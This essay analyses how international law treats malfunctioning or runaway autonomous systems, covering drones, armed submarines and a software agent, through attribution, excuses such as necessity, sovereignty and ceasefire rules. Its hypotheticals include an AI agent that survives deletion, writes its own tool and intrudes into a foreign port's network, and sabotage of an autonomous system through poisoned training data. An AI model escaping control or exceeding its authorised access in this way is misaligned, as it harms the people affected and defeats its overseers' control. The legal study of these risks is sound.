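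Even if none of the five articles attributes the agent's conduct to State A, the government may still be responsible for its own inaction. States must take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not harm other states, a duty called *due diligence*. In the Commission's example, private intruders seize an embassy. The host state is not responsible for what the intruders do, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. According to Just Security, states arguably owe this duty for AI agents too, whether the harm comes from malfunction or misuse.

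The duty is one of effort, so a state can meet it and still fail to prevent harm. Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024) lists its weaknesses. A government can plead that it did its best, or that nobody could have foreseen what an opaque model would do. The related rule on cross-border harm mostly concerns physical damage, which an intrusion into a port's computers may not cause. Still, State A would have to show that it had some regulation in place. State B could not pursue the firm under international law instead, because that law does not directly bind companies. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit group whose staff wrote the Just Security article, acknowledges this limit.

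### Is a malfunction an act at all?

State A might try a more radical defence, even for its own military drone. It could argue that a malfunction is nobody's act, and so cannot be an act of the state:

1. A state is responsible only for its own acts and omissions.
2. A state can act only through human beings.
3. No human being decided that the drone should cross the line.
4. So the crossing was not an act of the state, and the state is not responsible for it.

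The first two premises are sound. The Commission's commentary requires "some action or omission by a human being or group", and Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, finds the same assumption throughout the articles. The third premise is true by the definition of "malfunction". But the conclusion needs a further premise, that the human act must be a decision to do the very thing that broke the law, and the articles don't require this.

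Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, identifies the human act as the deployment of the weapon by a commander, who is an organ of the state. State B would not have to prove the commander was at fault or trace a causal chain from the order to the harm.

Boutin is more concerned about that chain. On Boutin's account, attribution needs human conduct that helped to cause the breach, and where to find that conduct depends on how the system works. If an operator really steers the system, the operator's conduct is enough. Some air defences fire by themselves once switched on, leaving the operator too little time for the power to abort to mean much, so the relevant conduct is the decision to deploy the system and set its limits. If software recommends targets and a person approves them, Boutin asks whether that person could really judge the recommendation,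 and if not, looks to the people who chose the software. Boutin suggests treating the system itself as acting under the state's direction or control within Article 8 only for a future system so independent that its link to any human becomes too weak. Boutin is uneasy about this because it makes the machine look like a legal person. Verfassungsblog reads Boutin as absolving the state in this last case, which seems unfair, since Boutin concludes that states face no "responsibility gap".

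Gaeta's criticism is stronger. It holds that if the decision to deploy is a close enough link for an air-defence system that nobody can realistically override, it should remain one when the system becomes more independent. Gaeta would leave causation out of attribution. Roberto Ago, whose reports to the Commission shaped these rules, held that a state has no physical conduct of its own, so every act of a state is some person's act that a legal rule assigns to it. Attribution then depends on whether the people who deployed the system were performing a function of the state. Gaeta also worries that governments already secretive about their military operations could blame software that nobody can explain. Gaeta's position seems more convincing for anything that a military crew launches.

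Jaemin Lee, another legal scholar, doubts that this reasoning can hold indefinitely. According to Verfassungsblog, Lee thinks state responsibility for AI will depend on what AI becomes. A system might one day escape human control so completely that it would be problematic to blame an owner who neither knew of its actions nor controlled them. Lee also suggests that an AI system to which a state delegates authority might count as an "organ" or "entity" under the articles. Pacholska makes a similar proposal for fully autonomous weapons, partly because it seems unfair to treat a commander as a wrongdoer for fielding a properly reviewed weapon that then failed. Pacholska acknowledges that this would be new law, and Verfassungsblog objects that the Commission wrote its articles with human beings in mind.

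Pacholska and Verfassungsblog assumed that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Sari's *Autonomous Lethal Drones / Autonóm, halálos drónok* discusses a June 2026 report that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers in mid-2024. However, Pacholska reserves the term "fully autonomous" for weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework, and a drone can choose its own targets without doing that. Gaeta's reasoning would also cover the test, because Ukrainian forces ran it.

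The no-act argument is stronger for software. Suppose State A's cyber command ran an agent in the spring and believed it had deleted every copy, but one survived and entered the port's network in the autumn with a tool it had written itself. By then it is hard to call the spring launch "the act". State B could instead point to an omission, such as the failure to delete the agent properly or to monitor for surviving copies. Omissions count as fully as actions, and the Commission notes that states have faced claims over them at least as often.

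Arguing that it meant no harm would not help State A much either. Unless the obligation requires a state of mind, as the ban on genocide does, the Commission holds that "it is only the act of a State that matters". In *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, Marques (2026) sees the law on cyber operations moving from intentions towards effects and foreseeability. The Stuxnet malware was reportedly aimed at specific industrial control systems but spread well beyond them, and Marques regards that sort of spread as foreseeable. Sabotage might not excuse State A, because techniques such as corrupting a model's training data are well known. In Marques's view, only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the causal chain between the state and the harm.

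Foreseeability, though, bears on whether a state breached an obligation, and obligations differ. Pacholska notes that a simple mechanical breakdown usually counts as *force majeure*, an excuse for events beyond a state's control, while an overlooked design flaw can itself make the state responsible.

### Three accidents under water

Three scenarios from the legal literature on AI and the resort to force show how much can depend on the standard of care. In each, State A operates armed uncrewed submarines that can fire without a human order.

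In one scenario, two of State B's warships pass peacefully through State A's coastal waters, as the law of the sea allows. State A's submarines mistake them for attackers and sink them. The firing is State A's conduct, but lawyers disagree about whether it is unlawful. On a strict reading of the UN Charter, State A has broken the ban on force however careful it was. On a more lenient reading, an honest and objectively reasonable mistake is no breach, and State A would have to show that it had built and tested the submarines properly. Governments have done little to settle the matter. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that it might not be responsible if it had acted on a mistake of fact, and several other governments, including Britain and France, seemed to agree.

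There is a good case for holding a state to a higher standard if it lets machines start shooting. Before deploying such a system, the state could have friendly hackers attack it, test it against a rival autonomous system, and insist on very high confidence in it. State A would probably fail that standard, because such tests should have exposed the error.

In another scenario, State B corrupts the data on which State A trains its submarines. The submarines mistake a cruise ship from a third country, State C, for a warship about to attack, and fire on the ship and on a naval operations centre in State C. If State B corrupted the data before State A finished testing, State A is probably responsible, because reasonable security and testing would have caught the problem. If State B broke in afterwards, State A has a better defence. State B may also be responsible if it could foresee that the submarines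 would fire at somebody. State B intended the submarines to misjudge threats, but not necessarily to attack anyone. State C would have to work all this out while deciding whether to hit back at State A. An immediate call from State A, perhaps with an offer to share the submarines' records, might persuade State C not to.

The remaining scenario involves no sabotage. State A's uncrewed submarines meet State B's just outside State A's coastal waters, and neither state has planned for an encounter with another uncrewed vessel. State A's submarines move closer and use active sonar to study the others. State B's submarines jam the sonar, as they were trained to do. State A's submarines treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, and State B's submarines sink them in response. All the submarines have acted as trained, and no human has decided to fight. Both states probably acted unreasonably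 by not foreseeing such a meeting, because uncrewed vessels are now common enough to make one likely.

Stopping a malfunctioning system could start a similar exchange. If State A jams its own runaway drone and State B's automated defences treat jamming as hostile, they may fire before anyone in either capital has contacted the other.

### What State B wants to know

Legal attribution gives State B's leaders little help in the first hour because it mostly leaves intention aside. A commander most wants to know the intention, since it is the best guide to what comes next. A drone that State A sent on purpose may be followed by others, while one that strayed probably won't be. A lawyer could correctly advise that either flight is an act of State A, but that would not help the commander decide whether to raise the alert. The advice could also do harm if ministers take "an act of State A" to mean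 "State A has attacked us".

The law is also slow. In August 1923, unknown attackers on Greek soil killed the Italian general Enrico Tellini and other members of an international commission marking out the Greek-Albanian border. Italy bombarded and occupied the Greek island of Corfu within days. The League of Nations later asked a group of jurists about Greece's responsibility. According to the International Law Commission, they answered that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent it and to catch the criminal. The League published their answer in April 1924, months after the Italians had left Corfu.

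Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) argue that cyber norms and confidence-building measures presume a human intention behind every action, whereas automated defences can now escalate a dispute by blocking or rerouting traffic across a border. The Commission's commentary contradicts their further claim that legal attribution depends on identifiable human intent. But they have a point about diplomacy, because an ambassador who asks what a state meant by an action will find it hard to believe that it meant nothing.

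A stopping act, unlike the malfunction, always results from someone's decision. When an officer of State A orders a missile launch, a jamming signal or a computer intrusion, the order is plainly deliberate and is State A's conduct under Article 4. State B may then also use the order as evidence about the malfunction.

State B may take State A's recalling or shooting at the drone as an admission. The act does reveal that the drone is State A's, but State A would have to tell State B that anyway. State B may also infer that if State A could stop the drone in the fifth minute, it could have done so in the first, and must have been in control throughout. The American Reaper over Afghanistan is a counterexample, since its controllers regained their link only after the missile had hit it. State A's lawyers may also resist a warning call for fear of conceding liability, but saying that the drone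 is State A's and that nobody sent it across the line does not concede that State A has broken any rule.

State B may also see State A's intervention as a second attack. This danger is greatest with the private firm's AI agent. Until State A intervenes, the intrusion at the port is a company's accident, and State A is responsible at most for its own lack of care. If State A's intelligence service then breaks into the port's computers to remove the agent, that is a deliberate intrusion by an organ of State A, and it gives State B reason to doubt that the agent got loose by accident. Due diligence still requires State A to act quickly, but it can do so at home and through the port's own staff.

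## When stopping the machine is itself unlawful force or trespass

Once State A's drone has crossed into State B's airspace, State A has a legal duty to stop it but no right to enter State B to do so. Article 30 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility requires a state to cease a wrongful act that is still going on, and an unauthorised flight continues for as long as the drone stays in State B's airspace. This duty doesn't permit a second breach, so State A still may not use force against State B, and its fighter or recovery team still needs State B's permission to enter.

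For the 400 seconds before the drone reaches the line, State A may do what it likes to its own aircraft over its own territory, but Article 30 does not yet apply because there is no breach to end. When the drone crosses the line, the duty to end the breach begins, but State A is no longer free to act as it likes.

But Article 30 doesn't prescribe a method, so State A can comply from its own territory by continuing to send recall commands and asking State B to shoot the drone down. The difficulty arises when these steps fail and State A is tempted to enter State B's territory to stop the drone.

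### Britain sweeps the Corfu Channel

The leading case on entering a neighbour's territory for a good reason arose in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. An Albanian battery fired at British ships there in May 1946. On 22 October Britain sent two cruisers and two destroyers through, partly to see whether Albania would fire again. The destroyer *Saumarez* hit a mine, and another destroyer, *Volage*, hit a second mine while towing it. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured. Minesweepers had cleared the channel in 1944 and 1945, so somebody had laid new mines since.

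In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice found that the squadron had sailed in line, one ship behind the other, and manoeuvred only after the first explosion, to save lives and the damaged ships. Albanian coastguards mistook the rescue for a hostile manoeuvre and reported that the squadron had been manoeuvring in combat formation. State B might similarly misjudge a fighter chasing a runaway drone.

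Britain then announced that it would sweep the channel. Albania refused to allow this in its territorial waters, and an international mine-clearance board approved a sweep only if Albania consented. When Britain named a date, Albania protested and proposed that a joint commission first decide which waters counted as the channel. The Royal Navy went ahead on 12 and 13 November, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers at a distance and a French officer observing. The sweep, called "Operation Retail", cut 22 mines, and Britain took two to Malta for examination.

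The two governments took the dispute to the International Court of Justice. By eleven votes to five, the judges held Albania responsible for the explosions, because it must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. They found the October voyage lawful by fourteen votes to two. They ruled unanimously against Britain on the minesweeping.

Britain had admitted that it lacked consent, but argued that the operation was extremely urgent because it had to secure the mines as evidence before the minelayers or the Albanian authorities removed them. The Court called this supposed right of intervention "the manifestation of a policy of force", and noted that only the most powerful states would be able to exercise it. Britain also pleaded self-protection, or self-help, which the Court rejected because relations between independent states depend on respect for each other's territory.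 Albania's failure to carry out its duties after the explosions, and its slow replies, were extenuating circumstances, but they didn't make the sweep lawful. Britain's only penalty was a declaration that it had violated Albanian sovereignty, which was what Albania had asked for.

### What the ruling means for a runaway drone

The judgment is discouraging for State A. Britain was the victim of the mines, gave notice, invited a foreign observer and kept its large warships at a distance, but still lost. A state whose own drone caused the danger can hardly claim a stronger right to enter. The ruling applies most directly to a recovery team, which, like Britain, would be collecting objects from foreign territory before someone else could get to them. State A's case would be weaker than Britain's because it would be removing evidence of its own fault.

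The comparison is looser for a fighter or a missile, and several of the differences help State A. Britain had three weeks to negotiate, whereas State A has minutes, and State B may not have answered its calls. State A would also be trying to prevent harm, perhaps to State B's own people, rather than collecting evidence. And the Court did not apply the modern test of necessity, which the International Law Commission settled half a century later. But the October voyage was lawful because ships have a right of passage through an international strait, and military aircraft have no such right over a neighbour's land.

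The unlawful sweep produced evidence that the minefield was recent, and Britain won that part of the case, so a cynical government might still conclude that trespass is worthwhile. But Albania could do little about an aircraft carrier in 1946, while State B has air defences and would use them long before any court ruled.

### Excuses that State A could plead

The 2001 articles list six circumstances in which conduct that would otherwise break an obligation is not wrongful. Two of them, self-defence and countermeasures, are responses to something the other state has done, so only the other four could apply to a malfunction. According to the United Nations commentary on the articles, the state that pleads one of these circumstances must prove it, because often only that state knows all the facts.

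| Excuse | What State A must show | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent (Article 20) | State B validly agreed to the act | The act went beyond what State B agreed to |
| Force majeure (Article 23) | An irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond State A's control, made it materially impossible to comply | The situation was due to State A's conduct, or State A had assumed the risk |
| Distress (Article 24) | The person acting had no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care | The situation was due to State A's conduct, or the act was likely to create as much danger or more |
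| Necessity (Article 25) | The act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and did not seriously impair an essential interest of State B or the wider world | State A contributed to the situation, or the obligation leaves no room for necessity |

**Force majeure** covers only conduct in which the state has no real choice, so it might excuse the drone's flight but could not excuse a missile that an officer decided to fire. Under the United Nations commentary, the plea applies when weather forces a state aircraft over a border by damaging it or causing a loss of control. A lightning strike on State A's drone might qualify. Harm caused by carelessness does not, even if it was accidental. In 1906, sailors at rifle practice on a French warship killed Lieutenant England, an American officer whose ship was entering the Chinese harbour of Chefoo. The United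 States accepted that the killing was unintentional, but still obtained reparation because the French officers should have stopped the firing as the ship came into the line of fire.

Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, accepts that force majeure can apply in war but argues that it should never excuse violations by autonomous weapons. The UN commentary weakens one possible defence of this rule, that a state accepts the risk of errors when it deploys a machine that chooses its own actions. Under the commentary, a state must assume a risk unequivocally and towards the states to which it owes the obligation, and launching a patrol hardly shows that a state has accepted the risk of lightning towards State B. The commentary also allows the plea if a state contributed to the situation only unwittingly and in good faith. Albader's rule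 therefore seems too broad for freak weather. It seems about right for most software faults and lost links, because radio links often fail and an event of an "easily foreseeable kind" does not count as unforeseen.

China pleaded force majeure in 2023, after one of its balloons entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January. The Pentagon acknowledged the balloon publicly on 2 February, according to McGill University's *The Curious Case of the Wayward Balloons*. Beijing said that winds had blown a civilian research airship off course, and expressed regret for what it called an unintended entry. An American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina on 4 February. Even a valid plea of force majeure would not have obliged the United States to leave the balloon alone.

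**Distress.** The usual case is a pilot who crosses a border to escape a storm or land a failing aircraft. In 1946 Yugoslav air defences twice attacked American military aircraft. The United States said the crews had entered only to escape extreme danger. Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, then forbade his forces to fire on such aircraft, and his government suggested agreeing on arrangements for emergencies and bad weather. An uncrewed drone has no one on board to save. Villagers underneath it may be in danger, but they are not in the care of State A's officers in the sense Article 24 requires. A fighter pilot whose engine fails during the chase could plead distress for an emergency landing, but not for the chase.

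Necessity is the most plausible excuse for firing across the line, because it covers deliberate choices. Its most encouraging precedent is Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967 and leaked oil towards the English coast. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil after other remedies failed, and no state protested. But the tanker lay outside any state's territorial waters, and Britain hadn't put it there.

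A closer precedent for a border crossing is the *Caroline*, a vessel carrying supplies to Canadian rebels. British forces entered the United States in 1837 to destroy it. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". State A will often have a choice of means. Instead of firing across the border, it can telephone State B and ask it to stop the drone, if State B has a battery in range and an officer answers.

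State A's own part in the emergency may also defeat its defence. Force majeure and distress fail only if the situation is "due" to the state's conduct, whereas necessity fails if the state "has contributed" to it. Tribunals look for a substantial contribution. In a 2007 case brought by the company Sempra, an arbitral tribunal found that Argentina had contributed substantially to the economic crisis on which it based its plea of necessity. State A chose to patrol near the line with armed autonomous aircraft, and if bad software or poor maintenance caused the fault, its contribution looks substantial. State A would have a better argument if State B's jamming had broken the link.

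A successful plea excuses State A only while the emergency lasts. If the link came back while the drone was over State B, as the American Reaper's did, State A would have to turn the drone round immediately, even if its cameras were gathering useful intelligence. It might also have to compensate State B for material losses. None of these excuses covers the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may not depart at all. The United Nations commentary includes the ban on aggression among such norms.

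State B's consent is the only secure basis for stopping the drone on its territory, because it makes the act lawful whatever caused the failure, even if State A was entirely at fault. The consent must be valid, however. A radar operator who says "go ahead" may lack the authority to admit a foreign fighter, and State A cannot rely on the answer if it should have known that. Permission to shoot down the drone would not cover landing a helicopter beside the wreck. Approval after the event only waives State B's claim, and a pilot cannot count on getting it. If State B does not answer a request, it has not consented.

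### When State B may call it force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the use of force between states, and Article 51 permits self-defence against an armed attack. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice reserved "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, as distinct from a mere frontier incident. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* notes, however, that the United States treats the two thresholds as the same. On the Court's view, State B can suffer unlawful force and still have no right of self-defence. It can then protest, demand reparation and take countermeasures that do not involve force.

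An unarmed drone that crashes in an empty field violates State B's sovereignty, but few lawyers would call that force. Some would also exclude very small acts of violence from Article 2(4), while others recognise no such minimum. A European Union inquiry into the 2008 war in Georgia cited the interception of a single aircraft as an example of an act too small to count. The threshold for an armed attack is higher. A claims commission on the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea held in 2005 that border clashes between small infantry units did not meet it, even if soldiers died. But if State A's drone fired its missiles into a barracks and killed thirty people, the scale and effects would be those of a serious attack.

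State A would reply that nobody intended what the machine did. The Australian Army Research Centre finds that intention is not generally an element of the ban on force, so a programming error can breach the ban if its effects are serious enough. The Nicaragua judgment gives State A some support because it associated force with coercion, and it is hard to see how an accident could coerce anyone.

The Court's 2003 Oil Platforms judgment helps State A more, at least on armed attack. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and in April 1988 a mine damaged an American frigate. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf after each incident. The Court held that the United States had not proved an armed attack by Iran. It observed that whoever fired the missile from more than 100 km away could not have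 aimed it at that particular ship. It also found no proof that an earlier mine, struck by another tanker, was meant specifically for American vessels. But it did not rule out that mining a single warship could justify self-defence.

A malfunction can sometimes be an armed attack, although those remarks, taken literally, might rule this out because nobody aims a malfunction. The judges were dealing with poor evidence about who had done what, and no government that had just lost thirty soldiers would accept a rule that a malfunction can never be an armed attack. Intention matters more clearly to what State B may do next. Self-defence must be necessary, usually to halt or repel an attack. If the drone has crashed and State B has good reason to believe that it was a lone runaway, there is nothing left to repel, and bombing State A's airbase would be unlawful retaliation. The case for force is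 stronger if State B has good reason to expect more drones.

State B might also mistake the fighter for an attacker and shoot it down while both aircraft are still over State A. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest error excuses the shot. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but non-binding study of cyber operations by legal experts, uses the test of whether a state's judgment was reasonable on the information it had at the time. The Oil Platforms judgment leaves less room for error, describing the requirement of necessity as "strict and objective". If reasonableness is the test, State A's telephone call has legal as well as practical value, because a mistake that might be reasonable before the call would be much harder to defend after an accurate warning that matched the radar picture.

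Once the drone or the fighter enters State B's airspace, State B can act to protect its territory without first proving a full armed attack, though it should warn a crewed aircraft and order it to leave or land if there is time. The pursuing pilot therefore loses legal protection and much of the benefit of the doubt by crossing the border.

If State A fires a missile into State B at its own drone, the act is harder to classify. State A has deliberately used a weapon inside State B, but against its own property. After Corfu Channel, it is hard to deny that this violates State B's sovereignty. Whether it is also a use of force is less clear. The Court found only a violation of sovereignty in Operation Retail, despite the aircraft carrier, and lawyers disagree about how much to infer from its silence on the Charter. If the missile or debris killed someone in State B, the case for calling it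 force would be much stronger, since State A chose to fire.

### Whose machine it remains

Article 8 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, allows pilotless aircraft to fly over another member state only with that state's special authorisation. This would cover a private survey drone but not State A's patrol drone, because Article 3 excludes state aircraft, including military ones, from most of the treaty. However, a separate clause of Article 3 forbids state aircraft to fly over another member state without permission. Neither rule makes an exception for a drone whose radio has failed.

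State A still owns its drone after it crosses into State B without permission. State A might also claim *sovereign immunity*, which protects certain state property from seizure and from foreign courts. This immunity is best established for ships. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea grants it to warships and to ships on government non-commercial service, but the convention defines a warship partly by its commander and crew, and does not define "ship". *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* (Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand all treat uncrewed craft as ships in at least some circumstances. Britain registered 23 such craft as vessels in 2021. The paper found too little agreement among other states for a rule of customary law.

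The United States asserted this immunity after Chinese forces seized an American underwater vehicle on 15 December 2016, about 50 nautical miles off the Philippines. The USNS *Bowditch*, a government survey ship, had been using it to collect data such as salinity and water temperature. The Pentagon demanded it back as a "sovereign immune vessel of the United States". China said its forces had picked up an unidentified device to protect passing ships. It returned the vehicle about five days later, as Schmitt and Goddard (2017) recount in *International Law and the Military Use of Unmanned Maritime Systems*.

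China may have returned the vehicle just to end the quarrel, not because it accepted the American legal argument. The vehicle was also outside anyone's territorial waters and, according to the United States, working normally. State A would have a weaker complaint if its armed boat drifted into State B's harbour, where State B would have to make it safe. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that a coastal state may not seize uncrewed craft in breach of the law of the sea, but immunity does not give a vessel a right to be wherever it ends up, or let State A enter the harbour to fetch the boat. The 2016 case shows that a state can recover its machine by asking for it, if it can tolerate the other side examining it first.

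### Removing an agent from foreign computers

The rules are less settled when State A's runaway system is a software agent in the port's computers. Governments agree that sovereignty extends to computers on their territory, but not on whether a remote intrusion violates it. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Britain holds that sovereignty is only a principle behind other rules, so violating it is not a separate breach of law. A growing number of states treat sovereignty as a rule in itself, but disagree about how much intrusion breaks it. The French and Iranian positions suggest that any unauthorised entry is enough, whereas New Zealand says some unauthorised entries are not.

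If State A's cyber command broke in and quietly deleted its own agent, it would therefore act lawfully on the British view and probably unlawfully on the French one. Most states that recognise the rule would find a breach if the clean-up damaged a crane or stopped the customs office from working. The agent may already have caused a breach by doing either of those things, because the Tallinn experts consider intention irrelevant here too. The separate ban on intervention is unlikely to apply, since it requires coercion and State A would not be trying to force any decision on State B.

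States generally regard cyber-espionage with little or no effect as lawful, so State A might be allowed to break in and read the port's files for evidence about its agent, but not to delete the agent from them. However, Britain made a similar argument about gathering evidence when it removed the mines, and that argument failed in 1949.

Necessity is a poor excuse here as well, because the port's staff can usually disconnect the infected machines themselves, and sometimes only they can. Stuxnet's makers had servers for controlling it, but the computers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant were not connected to a network, so the program had to run there on instructions already in its code and could not have received a recall order sent over the internet.

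State A again needs permission, and should describe exactly which machines it wants to enter and what it will delete. If the agent belongs to a private firm, State A may not need to enter at all, because the port can invite the firm's engineers to work under the supervision of port staff, as companies routinely do with software suppliers.

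## Malfunctions during a ceasefire

State A may normally shoot down its own drone without asking anyone while the drone is still over State A's territory, but a ceasefire can remove that freedom. If State A has promised not to fire any weapon near the ceasefire line, launching a missile at the drone breaks the promise, even if it harms nobody in State B. The ceasefire also gives State B another possible response, because a party that suffers a serious breach may declare the agreement over.

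### Truces, ceasefires and armistices

A *truce* is usually a short or informal pause in fighting, often in one place, like the one British and German soldiers arranged among themselves at Christmas 1914. A *ceasefire* is an agreement to stop shooting, with or without further terms. An *armistice* is traditionally a formal agreement between warring states that suspends military operations but leaves the state of war in place. People use these words loosely. *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022), a handbook for mediators from the UN's political department (DPPA), notes that no definition of a ceasefire is universally accepted and uses *ceasefire* for all of these arrangements.

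Whether an agreement is called a ceasefire or an armistice still matters somewhat in law, because the main treaty rules on breaches mention only armistices. But a written agreement between State A and State B to stop fighting along a line looks enough like an armistice for lawyers to apply those rules, whatever its title.

### The Hague rules of 1907

Articles 36 to 41 of the Hague Regulations, annexed to a 1907 convention on land warfare, set the rules for armistices. Under Article 36, an armistice suspends military operations by mutual agreement. If it has no end date, either side may resume fighting at any time after giving the agreed warning. Article 37 allows an armistice to cover the whole war or only certain forces in a certain area. Article 38 requires the parties to notify their authorities and troops officially and in good time. Under Article 39, the parties decide what contact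 the armies may have with local people.

Under Article 40, if one party seriously violates the armistice, the other may denounce it (declare it over) and, in urgent cases, resume fighting immediately. Under Article 41, if private persons violate it on their own initiative, the injured party may demand only punishment of the offenders or, if necessary, compensation.

These rules date from a time when states could lawfully go to war. Lawyers disagree about how far the UN Charter has since narrowed the right to resume fighting. On a strict view, State B could now resume fighting only if it had also suffered an armed attack. But a government that wanted to abandon a ceasefire would probably still cite Article 40 of the Hague Regulations.

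### Which rule fits a machine that nobody ordered to fire?

Suppose State A's drone, while still over State A, fires a missile across the ceasefire line without orders and kills three of State B's soldiers.

State A would like State B to treat the shot under Article 41, which stops an armistice from collapsing because of something neither government chose. State A's government chose this shot even less than it would have chosen one fired by an angry farmer. Punishment suits an accident only if somebody was careless, but the article allows State B to ask for compensation instead.

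The wording of Article 41, however, counts against State A, because a drone is not a private person and this one belongs to State A's air force, whose crew launched it. Article 3 of the convention, as reproduced on lagen.nu, a Swedish legal database, makes a state responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Even a soldier who fires without orders therefore falls outside Article 41 on its ordinary reading, and it would be odd if State A bore less responsibility because it had replaced the soldier with software.

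So Article 40 seems to be the right article, but it applies only to a *serious* violation, and the Regulations do not define "serious". State B could measure seriousness by the harm done, and three deaths might be enough, or by whether the violation shows that State A has stopped observing the armistice. The second measure fits the article's purpose better, because denouncing an armistice frees a state from restraints that its enemy no longer observes. A single malfunction that State A reports at once and tries to stop is poor evidence of bad faith, but a fourth identical malfunction after State A has refused to ground the aircraft is much better evidence.

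On this reading, a lone malfunction usually leaves State B with a claim for compensation, which is roughly what Article 41 would have given it. Unlike under Article 41, however, State A cannot count on this result, because State B initially decides what is serious. Article 41 fits better if a private firm's software agent gets into the port's computers during the ceasefire, although even then, perhaps nobody at the firm has done anything that deserves punishment.

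### Machines that miss the start of the ceasefire

Some machines will still be deployed when a ceasefire begins. CNAS points out that if they are working without a radio link, their operators cannot recall them. Fighting could then continue after both governments want it to end, or their inability to stop it completely could wreck the truce talks.

Suppose State A launches a drone at noon to hunt for radar stations. The drone has fuel for 30 hours and no communications link. At six that evening, State A and its enemy agree to a ceasefire that begins at midnight. The drone can keep attacking radar stations until six the next evening, 18 hours into the ceasefire.

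The drone is doing exactly what State A ordered at noon, so it has not malfunctioned in the usual sense. But State A has lost control of it, and State B will suffer the same damage either way. State A's legal position is also worse than after a fault, because it knew when it agreed to the midnight ceasefire that it could not deliver a complete halt. Article 38 requires State A to notify its troops in good time, which is possible only if orders can reach them, and the drone is not receiving any.

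The simplest remedy is to start the ceasefire later. UN DPPA says that some peace agreements leave an interval between signing and taking effect so that the parties can prepare. The interval can be several days or almost nothing. Negotiators agreed extra ceasefire measures for eastern Ukraine on 22 July 2020, which took effect just after midnight on 27 July. According to Naharnet's *What have Lebanon and Israel agreed to?* (2026), a ten-day ceasefire in Lebanon began at 5 p.m. Washington time on 16 April 2026, the same day that President Trump announced it. Almost no attack drone could stay in the air for four days, but some might for a few hours. Neither delay would be long enough for an uncrewed submarine with weeks of endurance, or for a software agent, which needs no fuel.

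State A could instead tell State B how many machines it can't recall, where they are and when they will run out of fuel. State B could then move its people or switch off its radars. But UN DPPA warns mediators that parties are generally reluctant to reveal the size, position and equipment of their forces, and undetectable target-seeking machines would be especially hard to disclose. A state that fits its machines with timers before negotiations start has less to disclose.

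The January 2025 ceasefire agreement between Israel and Hamas suspended military and surveillance flights over Gaza for ten hours a day, and for twelve on days when the sides exchanged hostages and prisoners. Under a clause like that, a drone that loses its control link and stays in the air twenty minutes too long breaks the agreement, even if it does nothing else wrong.

### Firing on one's own drone in a no-fire zone

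Even when State A can still reach a stray drone with a missile, some ceasefires forbid firing it. UN DPPA describes the 1991 arrangements for Western Sahara, where Morocco and the Polisario Front, an independence movement, agreed to a buffer strip 5 km wide that armed forces could not enter and a restricted area 30 km wide where firing weapons and flying military aircraft were banned. State A's patrol, 20 km from the line, would already have breached that agreement, and sending a fighter to stop the drone and firing a missile at it would each have been a further breach.

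Whether State A breaks a ceasefire by firing a missile at its own drone depends on how the ban is worded. Some ceasefires ban firing at any target. Others ban attacks on the other side, which leaves a state free to shoot down its own drone over its own territory.

Monitors may mistake even a permitted shot for an attack. UN DPPA distinguishes *monitoring* (following whether the parties comply) from *verification* (confirming what happened in a particular incident) and *investigation* (which can establish who was responsible and in what circumstances). A simple early ceasefire may have monitors but no means of verification. Monitors may also be far away. The OSCE, a European security organisation, used technology to watch eastern Ukraine partly to keep its staff out of danger, according to ZIF, a German centre for peace operations. A remote camera would record a launch and an explosion near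 the line, but not State A's reason for firing.

### What recent ceasefires say about drones

Three documents on halting the fighting in eastern Ukraine and between Israel and Lebanon contain no clause on malfunctions. OSCE's *Press Statement of Special Representative Grau* (2020) gives the unusually explicit orders that the Ukrainian army and the Russian-backed forces in Donetsk and Luhansk had to issue to their troops. The United States and France's *Announcement of a Cessation of Hostilities and Related Commitments* (2024) sets out the terms that Israel and Lebanon accepted in November 2024. Naharnet's *Full text of Lebanon-Israel framework agreement* reproduces the new framework that the two countries signed on 26 June 2026, after more fighting that year.

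| | Eastern Ukraine, July 2020 | Lebanon, November 2024 | Lebanon, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Neither side may operate "any types of aerial vehicles" | No Israeli offensive operations by air against Lebanese targets; nothing specific on drones or surveillance | Nothing specific; a Security Annex is to follow |
| Firing | Complete ban, including sniper fire | Ban on Israeli offensive operations, and on operations against Israel by armed groups in Lebanon | No general ban |
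| Shooting back | Only against an "offensive operation", on the leadership's order, after trying to coordinate | Both states keep their right of self-defence | Both states keep their right of self-defence |
| Monitor | OSCE monitoring mission | A committee with an American chair, including France, hosted by the UN force in Lebanon | A military coordination group with American participation; verification details to follow |
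| Complaints | Through a joint coordination centre; each side reports disciplinary action to the chair of the peace talks | To the committee and the UN force, and to the Security Council if either state wishes | No procedure yet |

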